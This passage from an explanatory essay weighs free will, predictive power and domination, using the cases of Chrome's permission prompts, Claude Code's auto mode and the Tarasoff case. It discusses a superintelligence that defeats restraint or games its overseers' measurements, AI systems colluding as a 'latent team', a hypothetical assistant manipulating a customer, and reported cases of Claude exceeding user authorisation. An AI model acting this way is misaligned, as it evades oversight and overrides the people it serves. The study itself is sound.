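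In a 2007 study that Nahmias and Thompson describe, some people read that thoughts, desires and plans completely caused a person's actions, while others read that chemical reactions and neural processes did. Earlier events determined the actions in both versions, but people who read the first were more willing to call the person free and responsible. Nahmias and Thompson propose that people hesitate to hold someone responsible when they think none of her reasons helped cause her behaviour. Their proposal is close to Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process behind an act respond to reasons.

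David Rose and Shaun Nichols read the evidence differently. They argued in 2013 that people first judge that someone in a deterministic world isn't free, and only then conclude that her reasons didn't affect what she did. Knobe and Nichols, in *Free Will and the Bounds of the Self*, agree that the worry is about bypassing but don't think it is a simple mistake. People who hear that John's brain states determine his actions may feel that his brain is deciding instead of him. Philosophers reply that John's brain states are part of John, but Knobe and Nichols doubt that this will fully reassure people, because the worry comes from how they normally think about what is part of a person.

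Carstensen found that people who think the mind is purely physical are more likely to take determinism to mean that the mind does nothing. When Carstensen corrected this misunderstanding, these people's ideas of free will no longer differed from those of people who think the mind is separate from the body.

The clearest evidence against the original results comes from *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*, in which Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves gave people a story about a man called Jim. Jim's universe is like "a train moving down the tracks", and only one choice is genuinely open to him at any moment. Anyone who knew everything about him and the history of the universe could always know in advance what he would decide. When Jim decided to walk his dog, 65 percent of people denied that he had free will and 22 percent agreed that he did. People were more divided about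 responsibility, with 44 percent denying it and 37 percent accepting it. In another version, Jim murdered a stranger and events in his brain fixed his choices. The free will answers hardly changed, but slightly more people held him responsible (46 percent) than not (39 percent).

Jim is as predictable as Jill, so predictability alone can't explain why most people call her free and him unfree. The main difference seems to be that the researchers told people that Jim had only one option. The researchers regard this as an accurate description of determinism, but a compatibilist will object that it asserts what is in dispute. The story also says that Jim "is not the only deciding factor" in what he does, which could make him sound like a bystander. The researchers checked whether people thought that Jim's choices made no difference to what he did. Their data fitted Nahmias's explanation, that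 this belief leads people to deny Jim free will, but also fitted the reverse explanation.

### Other countries and AI predictors

Most of the people in these studies were Americans, and many were students. Knobe and Nichols describe a study that found no significant differences between people in India, Hong Kong, Colombia and the United States. In all four places, most people said that nobody could be fully morally responsible in a universe where earlier events completely cause everything that happens.

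That question was about causes, not forecasts, and didn't mention any particular person, so the answers don't necessarily conflict with those about Jill. When Nichols and Knobe had earlier put the same abstract question to Americans, only 14 percent said that people in such a universe could be fully responsible. When they asked instead about Bill, who lives in that universe and kills his family to be with his secretary, 72 percent held him fully responsible. The international study used only the abstract question, so it doesn't show whether people in those countries would excuse Bill or think that a scanner made Jill less free.

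In more recent experiments, Naito and Shirado replaced the brain scanner with AI, but they mainly tested whether a supposed prediction changes what people choose. A person can change her choice because of a prediction and still regard the choice as free, so we can't infer from their results whether people would consider Jill's vote free if an AI had predicted it.

The dispute about determinism also continues. In a comment on The Experimental Philosophy Blog's *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), the philosopher Samuel Murray reported that people tend to give inconsistent answers when researchers ask them about determinism. Murray, Elise Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer call the difficulty of getting people to understand determinism and keep it in mind the "tracking problem", which is the subject of Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer's *Do People Understand Determinism?*

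### What surveys can settle

Surveys can test philosophers' claims about common sense. Of the people who read about Jill, 91 percent call her free, so it is wrong to claim that any ordinary person would think perfect brain prediction rules out free will. But the surveys can't establish that Jill is free. An incompatibilist can accept the result and reply that most of these people haven't noticed what the story implies. A compatibilist can say the same about the 65 percent who call Jim unfree.

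It is also unclear what people mean by "free will". After reviewing the psychological research in *Folk Conceptions of Free Will*, Lam and Yeung still call the term's meaning nebulous. People may not connect free will with the ability to decide otherwise as closely as philosophers do. In *Diverging lay intuitions about concepts related to free will*, Gavenas, Hieronymi and Maoz found that people gave both arbitrary and carefully considered decisions high ratings for free will and control, but their ratings of the ability to decide otherwise did not always match. If an incompatibilist and a survey participant mean different things by "free will", they may not disagree about Jill.

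Even if everyone agreed about Jill, that might not tell us what people would say about Mara. Jill agreed to wear the scanner, knows that scientists are predicting her choices, and votes in an election whose result they have no stated interest in. Mara doesn't know about the forecast, and the company behind it profits if she agrees. Survey participants also judged whether Jill was free and responsible, not whether her choice gave anyone permission to do anything. Someone could consistently judge Jill fully free and responsible and still think the company needs more than Mara's predicted yes before it may trade with her savings.

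## The kindly master and the friendly superintelligence: power that is never used

Fewer people called Jill's vote free when the scientists could have changed it, even though they left it alone. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, would say these people had noticed something important.

The republican tradition's standard example is a slave whose kindly master gives him no orders and lets him come and go as he likes. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes with you, this slave might be freer than many citizens. Republicans say he is unfree, because he can live this way only as long as his master lets him.

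The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to having open doors. He argued that a prisoner can't become free by losing the wish to leave, so the doors a person doesn't want to use have to be open too. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even if he leaves them all open, anyone who walks through depends on his will. The republican objection is to the intervener's power, so it applies even if Frankfurt is right that an intervener who never acts leaves Jones fully responsible.

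### When one agent dominates another

In 1996, the republican philosopher Philip Pettit defined domination this way: one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies this definition to algorithms.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts four things as interference: removing one of a person's options, replacing it (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. An employer who could fire a worker for criticising the government therefore dominates her, even if he lets her say what she likes at election time.

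Misrepresentation includes manipulating how someone understands an option, as well as lying about it. So in the redirection version of Mara's example, whether the unsent messages would be interference depends largely on what they would say. They would not be interference if they gave her accurate information that bears on her worries, but they probably would be if they exaggerated her fear of a poor old age until she stopped thinking about the fees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) reports Marilyn Friedman's objection that Pettit's view seems to make a dominator of anyone persuasive enough to talk gullible people out of their savings. Pettit can reply that honest persuasion isn't interference, but that a gifted manipulator whom nobody can hold to account is rightly called a dominator. From here on, we will assume that the assistant's messages would be manipulative.

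Some philosophers deny that software can dominate anyone, because it has no will. In a paper Hamilton discusses, Sparks and Jayaram take this view but accept that a bank can impose its will through a loan algorithm. In the same way, the company behind Mara's assistant could dominate her through it.

Mara doesn't have to know about the messages for this to be true. Pettit says that people who learn only afterwards that someone had such power over them will see that they were not fully free at the time. But the company does have to know about the messages. Suppose the previous owner of a man's house left a key to the house next door in a drawer, and the man has never looked there. He has what he needs to get in, but he isn't yet able to use it.

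Nobody can have complete protection from other people, so Pettit needs to say how much is enough. He requires it only for "basic liberties", the choices that matter most for living well in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs or moving house. People have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye and the other's power to interfere gives them no good reason for fear or deference. Pettit calls this the eyeball test. A timid citizen can pass it and a defiant slave can fail it, because it depends on the reasons people have rather than on how they feel. The law doesn't have to prevent trivial interference, and sometimes the prospect of being shunned is enough to restrain the powerful.

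### Measuring freedom by probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject this account. They hold that how free someone is to do something depends on how likely it is that others would stop them *if they tried* (Carter and Shnayderman 2018, *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*).

This already explains much of what is wrong with slavery. A slave might be able to insult his master today or go to market tomorrow, but not both. So he has fewer combinations of actions open to him than a free person, even if he avoids trouble by flattering his master every day. A kind master may also lose his temper or sell the slave to someone worse, which makes interference more likely.

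The two views still disagree about a master who would almost certainly never interfere, whatever the slave did. Carter and Kramer would say that this slave has considerable freedom. Goldwater notes that they concede that interference with a slave then becomes a matter of likelihood, and Pettit doesn't think this adequately explains why the slave is unfree. Defenders of the probability view reply that such a master is highly unrealistic and that his slave would have no reason to live in fear.

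The political scientist Ian Shapiro describes a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black children. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. A republican can answer that he has power over all of them, and that the black children are worse off because they also have to expect a beating. This is a good answer, but it concedes that the probability of attack matters a great deal, even if it isn't what makes the bully's power domination.

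### Mara's one percent

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Mara will lean towards refusing the assistant. If she does, the system will send its messages, which always work. The chance that it interferes with her is therefore 1 percent.

On the probability view, Mara's freedom to refuse depends on how likely interference is *if* she tries to refuse. That probability is 100 percent, so Carter and Kramer would say that she isn't free to refuse, and Pettit would agree. Calling her 99 percent free uses the wrong probability.

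A kindlier company might have the same messages but send them to only one in a hundred people who lean towards refusing. Carter and Kramer would then call Mara almost completely free to refuse, but Pettit would say the company still dominates her.

Real forecasts are sometimes wrong, which makes the two views differ further. Suppose the company has 10,000 customers like Mara, 100 of whom would refuse if left alone, and it sends the messages to everyone its program flags. A weaker program flags 60 of these 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the others, while a better program flags 99 and wrongly flags ten.

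| | Weaker forecast | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who get the messages | 555 | 109 |
| Chance that a given customer gets them | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Chance that someone who leans towards refusing gets them | 60% | 99% |
| Could the company send them to anyone it liked? | Yes | Yes |

If we only counted cases of interference, the better program would seem to make customers freer, because it interferes with about a fifth as many people. By Carter and Kramer's measure, it makes them much less free to refuse, because someone inclined to refuse now has a 1 percent chance of getting past the system, down from 40 percent. Pettit's verdict stays the same, because the company could have sent the messages to everyone all along.

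Carter (2008) points out in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* that the two definitions might give the same answers either because power and probable interference are the same thing or because they are different things that usually occur together. Mara's case supports the second explanation, since a better forecast changes the probability of interference without changing what the company can do.

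### What a forecast adds to power

A forecast is useful to someone who, unlike the kindly master, minds what other people choose but would rather not be seen to interfere.

If the company sent manipulative messages to all 10,000 customers, some would discuss them with each other, and a journalist or regulator would probably hear about it. With the better program, only 109 people get such messages, and each set is different because it addresses that person's worries. The other customers see a polite assistant that has never pressured them. They might take this for goodwill, when the company has only predicted, correctly, that it didn't need to act. So they can learn little about how the company would treat a refusal from its long record of leaving people alone.

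This also complicates Pettit's verdict on the table. If a scandal would have stopped the company from messaging everyone, the company didn't really have the power to do so at will. The better forecast then gives it a power it lacked, by making interference rare enough to go unnoticed, and so prediction creates some of the domination.

Some critics doubt that a power nobody notices can make anyone less free. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who secretly kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. He agreed that everyone was a little less safe than they thought, but found it absurd to say that they became freer when the general gave up his missiles.

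*Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* defends the conclusion that Gaus found absurd, that the general reduced other people's freedom because only his own inclinations held him back. On this view, the case is a sign that their institutions were protecting them badly. Other republicans avoid the conclusion by requiring a social relationship in which people take one another's likely actions into account. That would exclude the general, but it is less clear that it would exclude the company, which already deals with Mara and studies her reactions.

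### Would a friendly superintelligence be our master?

The largest gap in power we can imagine would be between people and a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds them at nearly everything. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of future computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Many people who worry about this hope to make such an AI friendly.

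Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that an AI's friendliness would not be enough to keep us free, because the pets of kind owners are still pets. An AI that interfered only for our own good would be a benevolent dictator. Sparrow says that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". This means a government has to justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and they have to be able to stop it if they aren't convinced, as a last resort by overthrowing it. An AI might consult us and listen carefully, but writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it.

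Sparrow argues that we would not be free even if engineers could guarantee that the AI would never want to harm us, because it still could harm us if it wanted to. To leave us free, it would have to be *unable* to act against our interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to. The difference is like the one between a forecaster who is always right and one who could not be wrong. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and isn't sure that a machine with them would count as an agent. Fixing its motives permanently would also be dangerous if its idea of our interests differed from ours. Sparrow concludes that if research might really lead to superintelligence, we should reconsider whether to do it.

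Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same reasoning would count against God:

1. We should want to be free.
2. Nobody is free while something dominates them.
3. If God existed, God would dominate everyone.
4. So we should hope that there is no God.

By Sparrow's argument, God's goodness wouldn't make us free, because benevolence isn't enough and nobody could overthrow God or meet God as an equal. Luck adds that people regard God as an agent even though a perfectly good God can't want to do evil, so a machine that couldn't want to harm us might be an agent too.

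This comparison is a problem only for people who would like God to exist. An atheist who finds the idea of a heavenly ruler oppressive could accept all four steps. But Luck also has a non-religious reason for rejecting the first step. In Luck's example, people use a friendly AI to make themselves rich and decadent, then decide to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that can't act against human interests has to let them, whereas one that can stops them. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though the AI in it dominates humanity.

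Luck concludes that we should want *optimal* rather than maximum freedom. The right kind of AI would leave people as free as possible while keeping the ability to step in when it should. Parents have a similar power over young children, and most people think they should, though Luck admits that adults aren't vulnerable in the way children are.

This is a good argument that domination can be worth accepting, but it doesn't show that a friendly AI wouldn't dominate us, and Luck doesn't claim it does. Sparrow also allows that we might sometimes have good reason to agree to become an AI's pets. The harder problem is that Luck stipulates that the AI in the story was right to step in. The people it stopped would have no way to test that, and an AI that was wrong about the aliens could stop them just as easily. Luck also isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent.

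### Does everyone dominate everyone?

Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book Pettit answers in *Domination and Subordination*, thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with slavery. He thinks its main evil is ranking below another person. As Pettit reads him, this requires the weaker party to be aware of the other's power in some way. Kolodny also holds that a person can rank below another person but not below an organisation.

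Pettit illustrates the difference with Nora and Torvald from Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. If Torvald meant entirely well and regretted the power that the law gave him over his wife, Nora would no longer be his inferior in Kolodny's sense, but he would still dominate her until the law changed. Mara's case separates the two theories even more sharply. A company holds the messages, and she has never heard of them, so she seems to have no complaint of inferiority against the company. If she has a complaint about the power itself, Pettit's theory, rather than Kolodny's, explains it.

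Kolodny objects that republicans worry about what happens in other possible worlds when they should care about this one. Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. If your neighbour has a key to your house, it is possible *for* her to walk in, and that is a fact about the actual world, however unlikely she is to do it. If she has no key, it may still be possible *that* she will get one later. Pettit thinks this second possibility should worry you only as far as it is probable, so he relies on probability too, but only for powers that nobody has yet.

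The distinction matters most for what the political scientist Keith Dowding calls the coalition problem. Whatever you might do, some group of people could stop you if they joined forces. If that is enough for domination, everyone is dominated all the time, and no government could change that. Kolodny and Thomas Simpson both raise this problem against Pettit.

Pettit answers that people who could gang up on you form an agent with power over you only when each knows that the others would join in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a professor and a homeless man. A class of students could drive the professor out of the room, but normally no student can count on the rest to help. But when the homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, any diner who objects can expect the staff and the other diners to help remove the man. The republican philosopher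 Frank Lovett calls such a group a latent team.

Kolodny replies that ignorance of this kind is hardly an external barrier, and that people are likely to discover their shared power eventually. Pettit accepts the second point but says it shows only that domination may come later. His answer seems right about the professor, who can reasonably ignore the danger. But it makes a person's freedom depend on what hostile people know about one another, and forecasts could supply that knowledge. If a program showed each student an accurate forecast of how many others would join in, the class could become a latent team overnight, without any change in what the students wanted.

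### What would count as a check

Kolodny also asks who could restrain a powerful state without becoming a new master. If the public can check the government, it could presumably also let the government persecute someone. Pettit replies that the public is more like a team with a few ready-made plans, such as voting, protesting and going to court, than like a company, which can make new plans for any purpose. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but they have no joint plan for attacking cyclists.

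Pettit thinks such checks protect individuals well enough if people who lose out from a decision have good reason to see their loss as bad luck. People who learn that a new prison will be built near their homes may be angry, but the system should give them reason to believe that the decision didn't depend on officials' hostility towards them.

A law against manipulative messages could be a check on Mara's company if inspectors could see what the system had ready to send and the penalties were high enough to deter it. The law could work even if the messages were still physically possible to send. A promise never to send them would not be a check, because the company could break it whenever it liked.

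A superintelligence is much harder to check. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) compares it with a central bank, which knows more about money than the politicians who oversee it. The politicians can still see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them, or change its mandate. These safeguards work because the politicians can judge the bank's performance for themselves. The safeguards would all fail if an AI were so far ahead of its overseers that they couldn't judge it. The AI could also predict how people would measure its performance, and influence the measurements.

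Rost therefore argues that a legal right to switch the AI off would not be enough. People would also need to be able to use that right in practice, with the abilities they have. It might help to limit the AI to tasks whose results people can judge, and to have several systems with different aims check one another. But Rost thinks nobody yet has an adequate account of what freedom from domination would mean if the gap in ability were permanent.

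Several systems would be safer than one only if they restrained each other. If each could predict that the others would go along with it, they would be like the diners in the restaurant, and people would be no better protected than the homeless man.

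## Permission prompts that depend on a forecast of the answer

A company that can't change Mara's mind may still get the answer it wants by choosing when to ask. In the selection version of her example, the assistant does this by postponing its request from Monday to Thursday (selective solicitation).

Software can use a forecast of someone's answer in three ways. It can hold back a request that the person would probably refuse, wait for a moment when they would probably agree, or skip the request and proceed as if they had said yes. Google's web browser, Chrome, holds back requests on a very large scale, and its developers have published detailed studies of the results.

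### Holding back requests in Chrome

A website needs a user's permission to send notifications, such as news alerts, and Chrome asks for it on the website's behalf. Most people don't want the notifications. In March 2020, users granted only 10 percent of these requests on desktop computers and 21 percent on Android phones, according to *“Shhh...be quiet!”* (Bilogrevic, Engedy and colleagues, 2021). Google therefore designed a quieter prompt. On desktop computers, a small crossed-out bell by the website's address replaced the usual box with "Allow" and "Block" buttons. Users could click the bell to allow notifications.

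In an early test, some users saw only quiet prompts, and the share of requests they granted was 79 to 98 percent lower than with the ordinary prompt, depending on the design. Making a prompt quiet therefore comes close to refusing on the user's behalf, so it matters a great deal which requests Chrome quiets.

The 2021 paper also reports a ten-day trial with more than 40 million users, half of whom could get quiet prompts. Chrome decided when to show them using simple rules, without a trained model. It showed them on websites that people blocked unusually often, and to users who had refused three requests in a row within 28 days. Unnecessary actions, such as clicking "Block", fell by up to 30 percent, while average grant rates per user fell by less than 5 percent (from 10 to 9.8 percent on desktop computers and from 20.1 to 19.1 percent on Android).

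These rules affected few requests, so Google replaced the three-refusals rule with a neural network, which Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues described in 2024 in *Don't Interrupt Me*. Its inputs were:

- whether the website wanted to send notifications or to know the user's location
- how often the user had granted, blocked, closed or ignored requests in the past 28 days
- how many ordinary prompts the user had seen in that time
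- whether the user had clicked or typed just before the request
- whether the device was a computer or a phone

Google set the threshold so that at least 95 percent of the model's forecasts that a user wouldn't grant a request would be correct. Chrome used the model only for people who had seen at least four ordinary prompts in the past 28 days. In June 2023, Chrome used it to choose how to show 43 percent of notification requests on desktop computers, and showed 96 percent of those quietly.

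Users granted only about 1 percent of the requests that the model had made quiet, so by that measure it was right 99 percent of the time. In 2020, forecasting a refusal for every desktop notification request would have been right about 90 percent of the time. The 99 percent figure also overstates the model's accuracy, because people are less likely to grant a request when the prompt is quiet. Suppose that users would have granted 50 of every 1,000 quiet requests if the prompt had been ordinary, which is the most that Google's threshold allowed, and that they still granted ten of those 50. In the other 40 cases, the forecast of a refusal came true only because Chrome acted on it.

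Harbach and colleagues also surveyed 13,109 people from 156 countries just after Chrome had shown them a quiet prompt. Of those asked, 84 percent found this at least moderately helpful, and 10 percent felt very or extremely uneasy about it. About half had not noticed the prompt before the survey mentioned it. When asked how they would allow the request after all, only 40 percent chose something that would have helped.

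A quarter of those asked said they were very or extremely likely to allow the request, but only about 1 percent of users do. Harbach and colleagues suggest that people's behaviour often differs from their stated intentions. That is plausible, but some of these people may simply have missed the prompt or not known how to reverse it, in which case Chrome refused a request that they would not have refused. Their number is hard to estimate because only 1.3 percent of the people invited began the survey.

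Chrome also keeps checking its forecasts by showing the ordinary prompt for between 15 and 30 percent of the requests it could make quiet, which gives the model new data. It stops using the model when someone has seen fewer than four ordinary prompts in 28 days, so a person who sees only quiet prompts will soon get ordinary ones again.

Newer versions use more information. *Permissions Prediction Service*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project Chrome is based on, describes several models. If users have agreed to share browsing data with Google, a model on their device can use an image of the page, and sometimes its text, to rate how relevant the request is. A second model, on Google's servers, combines this rating with the user's past answers and the website's address. For other users, Chrome relies on a small model that uses only past answers and a few details of the request.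 Island's *Looking Inside Chromium's On-Device AI Stack* (2026) gives its size as 31 kilobytes. With either method, Chrome uses the quiet prompt only if the model rates a grant "very unlikely", and it shows the ordinary prompt if the model fails.

Chrome now also withdraws some permissions that users have already given, in effect treating their earlier consent as lapsed. It does this when a user has not recently engaged with a website, and the user can restore the permission later (Buonomo, Li and Davawala, 2026, *The multi-layered defenses that harden Chrome against abusive notifications*).

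Chrome differs from Mara's assistant in two ways. It holds back requests from other companies' websites to spare users an interruption, whereas the assistant holds back its own request to improve its chance of getting a yes. And when Chrome wrongly predicts that a user would refuse, the user misses some notifications but gives nothing away.

### Waiting for a yes

Websites can choose when to ask for notification permission without forecasting what any particular person will do. Agarwal and Sartori (2026), in *Lighter notification prompts on Android*, advise websites not to ask as soon as a page loads. A shop might instead offer delivery updates just after a customer places an order, when the purpose of the notifications is clear.

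Good timing can also help people think. In a laboratory experiment that Bilogrevic and colleagues describe, people made twice as many errors when interrupted during a task as when interrupted between tasks. A request at a quiet moment may therefore get a better answer as well as a more favourable one. But a program built to get a yes will prompt Mara when she is likely to agree, whether or not she is thinking well.

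Suppose that Mara would agree to the assistant's request at 20 percent of moments. A forecaster flags 90 percent of those moments, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. This is what it would do with 100 typical moments:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would say yes | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| She would say no | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

If the assistant asks only at flagged moments, she says yes 18 times out of 26, or 69 percent of the time. If it asked at random moments, she would say yes 20 percent of the time. The forecaster changes when the assistant asks her, but not what she would answer at any given moment.

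The difference grows if the assistant can ask again after a refusal. The next table is based on the assumptions that her answer at one moment doesn't affect her answer at the next and that she never gets annoyed.

| Requests the assistant may make | Chance of at least one yes, random moments | Chance of at least one yes, flagged moments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 69% |
| 2 | 36% | 91% |
| 3 | 49% | 97% |
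| 5 | 67% | 99.7% |

Real people get annoyed by repeated requests, which would lower these figures. But if the requests continue until the person agrees, even someone who would refuse at most moments is likely to agree eventually. Chrome limits repeated requests. A website can't ask again after a user clicks "Block" unless the user changes the setting, and closing the prompt three times in a row also stops the requests.

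The company can now infer little from Mara's yes. Suppose it has 1,000 customers like her and 1,000 like Omar, who would agree at 80 percent of moments. If it asks everyone once, at a random moment, 200 people like Mara and 800 like Omar agree, so 80 percent of those who agree would usually want the service. If it instead asks each person up to three times at flagged moments, and the forecaster is just as good at predicting Omar's answers, about 970 people like Mara agree, and so do nearly all 1,000 like Omar. Someone who agrees is then almost as likely to be a person who would usually refuse as one who would usually agree.

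Mara's yes might be her best judgement, even though she refuses at most moments. She may refuse because she is busy, and the other 20 percent may be the evenings when she has time to read about the fees. But if the forecaster flags the evenings after a fall in the market, when she is frightened, her yes is much less likely to reflect what she thinks in general. The calculation is the same in both cases, so the company can't tell from its success rate which kind of moment it is choosing.

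### Is it wrong to choose the moment?

The company can say that it did nothing to Mara's reasoning. On Thursday she understood the offer, agreed for her own reasons and could have refused. Any request has to be made at some time, and the company had no duty to choose a time when she was likely to refuse.

Another defence of these prompts is that good friends also consider the likely answer before they ask. Someone who needs help moving house will not ask a friend who has just come off a night shift. People who know each other well are often good at predicting the answer, and few would say that this makes the friend's agreement less free.

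This comparison helps the company less than it might seem, because a considerate friend usually wants an answer that the other person will still be happy with next week. If he knew that she said yes to everything after two glasses of wine and regretted it the next day, he would avoid asking then, even though a forecast would show that she was most likely to say yes at that time. He would also accept a no rather than wait for a better evening to ask again.

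The main objection is that a request made only when it will succeed no longer tests the proposal. Normally, if most people refuse, the person asking learns that the fee is too high or that the service is not worth having, and may have to improve the offer. The company might report that 97 percent of the customers it asked had agreed, but most of that success could come from the forecaster. No one hears Mara's reasons for refusing on Monday, which might have led to a lower fee.

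A defender could answer that sellers have no general duty to collect refusals. A shop that stops advertising umbrellas in dry weather isn't hiding anything from its customers. That seems right, and it suggests that the objection is mainly about evidence. The objection gives us a reason to distrust the company's acceptance rate, but it doesn't show that Mara's yes on Thursday was invalid. The company could fix much of the problem by asking some customers at random moments and publishing how many agree, much as Chrome keeps showing some ordinary prompts.

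Some of the objection is about power, though. The company uses its forecast of her answer to choose when to ask, much as Molina's God uses middle knowledge to choose the circumstances in which people act. The company has far less power over her than God would, because its forecasts can be wrong and it controls only the timing. But she can't take the timing into account if she doesn't know it was chosen. If the assistant told her, "We waited until you were likely to agree," she could decide to sleep on it.

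### Taking a yes for granted

A company that is very confident its users will say yes may be tempted not to ask them. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming assistant, writes and runs code on a person's computer, and it used to ask permission by default before many of its actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these prompts. A program that always assumed a yes would save people a lot of clicking, but it would be wrong 3 percent of the time.

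But the approvals don't show that people considered each action and wanted it. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they can be critical when a request gets their attention. Most individual actions are probably harmless, which explains part of the difference, but habit seems to explain some of it too. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the program and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which never ran whatever the tester answered. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

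The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Even so, the result shows a problem with relying on forecasts of people's answers, because accurate forecasts reproduce people's inattention along with their preferences. A program that forecast every tester's answer perfectly would have approved the dangerous command for the other 910 testers (86 percent).

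Claude Code's automatic mode, by contrast, lets the program act without asking unless an automated check blocks the action. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that this mode would become the default for new sessions on several of its plans. The check judges how risky an action is and whether the user has authorised it, rather than forecasting whether the user would click "approve". For example, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise the program to delete a whole batch of them. In the comparison with the testers, the check blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands.

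Judging what someone has authorised is also difficult. In an earlier evaluation, the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by something the user had said or approved earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

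Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a system that does forecast the user's answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, they asked 205 people to decide which personal data an imaginary assistant could share in various situations. A model then predicted their other decisions, so that a future assistant could answer on their behalf. It was right 85.1 percent of the time overall and 94.4 percent for its most confident predictions. Participants often gave too much or too little permission, so a model that copied their decisions perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

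In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed another 115. They recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approvals as stable preferences, because people may be approving out of fatigue. A long record of approvals may make someone's next answer easy to predict while showing little about what they want.

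### Why a predicted yes is not a yes

Better forecasts would still leave part of the problem. Suppose the assistant can predict with certainty that Mara would agree to let it trade with her savings if it asked her on Thursday evening. It starts trading without asking her.

Philosophers call the agreement that someone would have given if asked "hypothetical consent". Ronald Dworkin criticised the idea in *The Original Position*, a 1973 article about John Rawls. Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

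The company might answer that Mara, unlike the owner, has not learned anything new. But suppose a visitor takes the painting on Monday and leaves $100 on the table, knowing that the owner would have accepted. The owner has less to complain about than the victim of an ordinary theft, but the visitor has still taken the painting without permission and made a decision that was up to the owner.

Dworkin thought hypothetical agreements had some use. If everyone would have agreed to a rule in advance, this may be because the rule is fair, and its fairness is a reason to follow it. The imagined agreement only draws attention to that reason. Similarly, the low fee and Mara's dislike of managing her savings are good reasons for the assistant to make her an offer, but they don't give it permission to trade.

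David Enoch later defended a limited role for hypothetical consent in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017). He distinguishes two things that people value as autonomy. Sovereignty is having the final say over one's own affairs, and non-alienation is having a life that fits one's deepest commitments. He argues that what a person would have agreed to can matter to non-alienation, even though it can't replace actual consent where sovereignty is at stake.

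An unconscious patient shows why this is plausible. Her doctors can't ask her, so she can't have the final say. They can still choose the treatment that fits her values, and what she would have said is good evidence of which treatment that is. If they know she would have refused an operation on religious grounds, that seems to count against it even if it would be good for her health.

Mara is awake, and the assistant can ask her with a single message. A forecast of her answer might help it manage her savings in line with her values, but she wouldn't have the final say if it acted on the forecast without asking. By the definition of autonomy used here, the result would fit her reasons, but someone else would govern the choice.

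People sometimes act on a presumed yes without wronging anyone. A colleague may borrow a pen from an empty desk because little is at stake, the owner can easily object, and most offices accept it. Similarly, a program may read a file in the project it has been told to work on, but it should not trade with someone's savings unless she has already agreed to it.

Mara would say yes at 20 percent of moments and no at the rest, so whether she would agree depends on when she is asked. A company that relied on her hypothetical consent would have to decide which moment to imagine asking her, and it would have an obvious incentive to pick one when she would say yes, such as a Thursday.

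## The therapist who foresaw a killing: responsibility for a choice one could have prevented

A program that can forecast that Mara will say yes might also forecast that she will regret it. If the company keeps quiet, does some of the responsibility for her choice pass from her to the company? Courts have faced similar questions about choices with much worse results. The best-known case began when a patient told his therapist that he was going to kill someone.

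### What the therapist knew

On October 27, 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff, who had turned him down. Her parents sued the university and several of its staff. According to the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976), they alleged that in August Poddar had told Lawrence Moore, a psychologist at the university hospital, that he would kill a girl when she came home from Brazil. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify.

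Moore and two colleagues decided that Poddar should go to a mental hospital for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers detained Poddar, thought he seemed rational, and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The head of psychiatry then asked for Moore's letter back, ordered staff to destroy the copies and Moore's notes, and took no further steps to have Poddar detained. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. (In the criminal case, the court dated the letter to October.)

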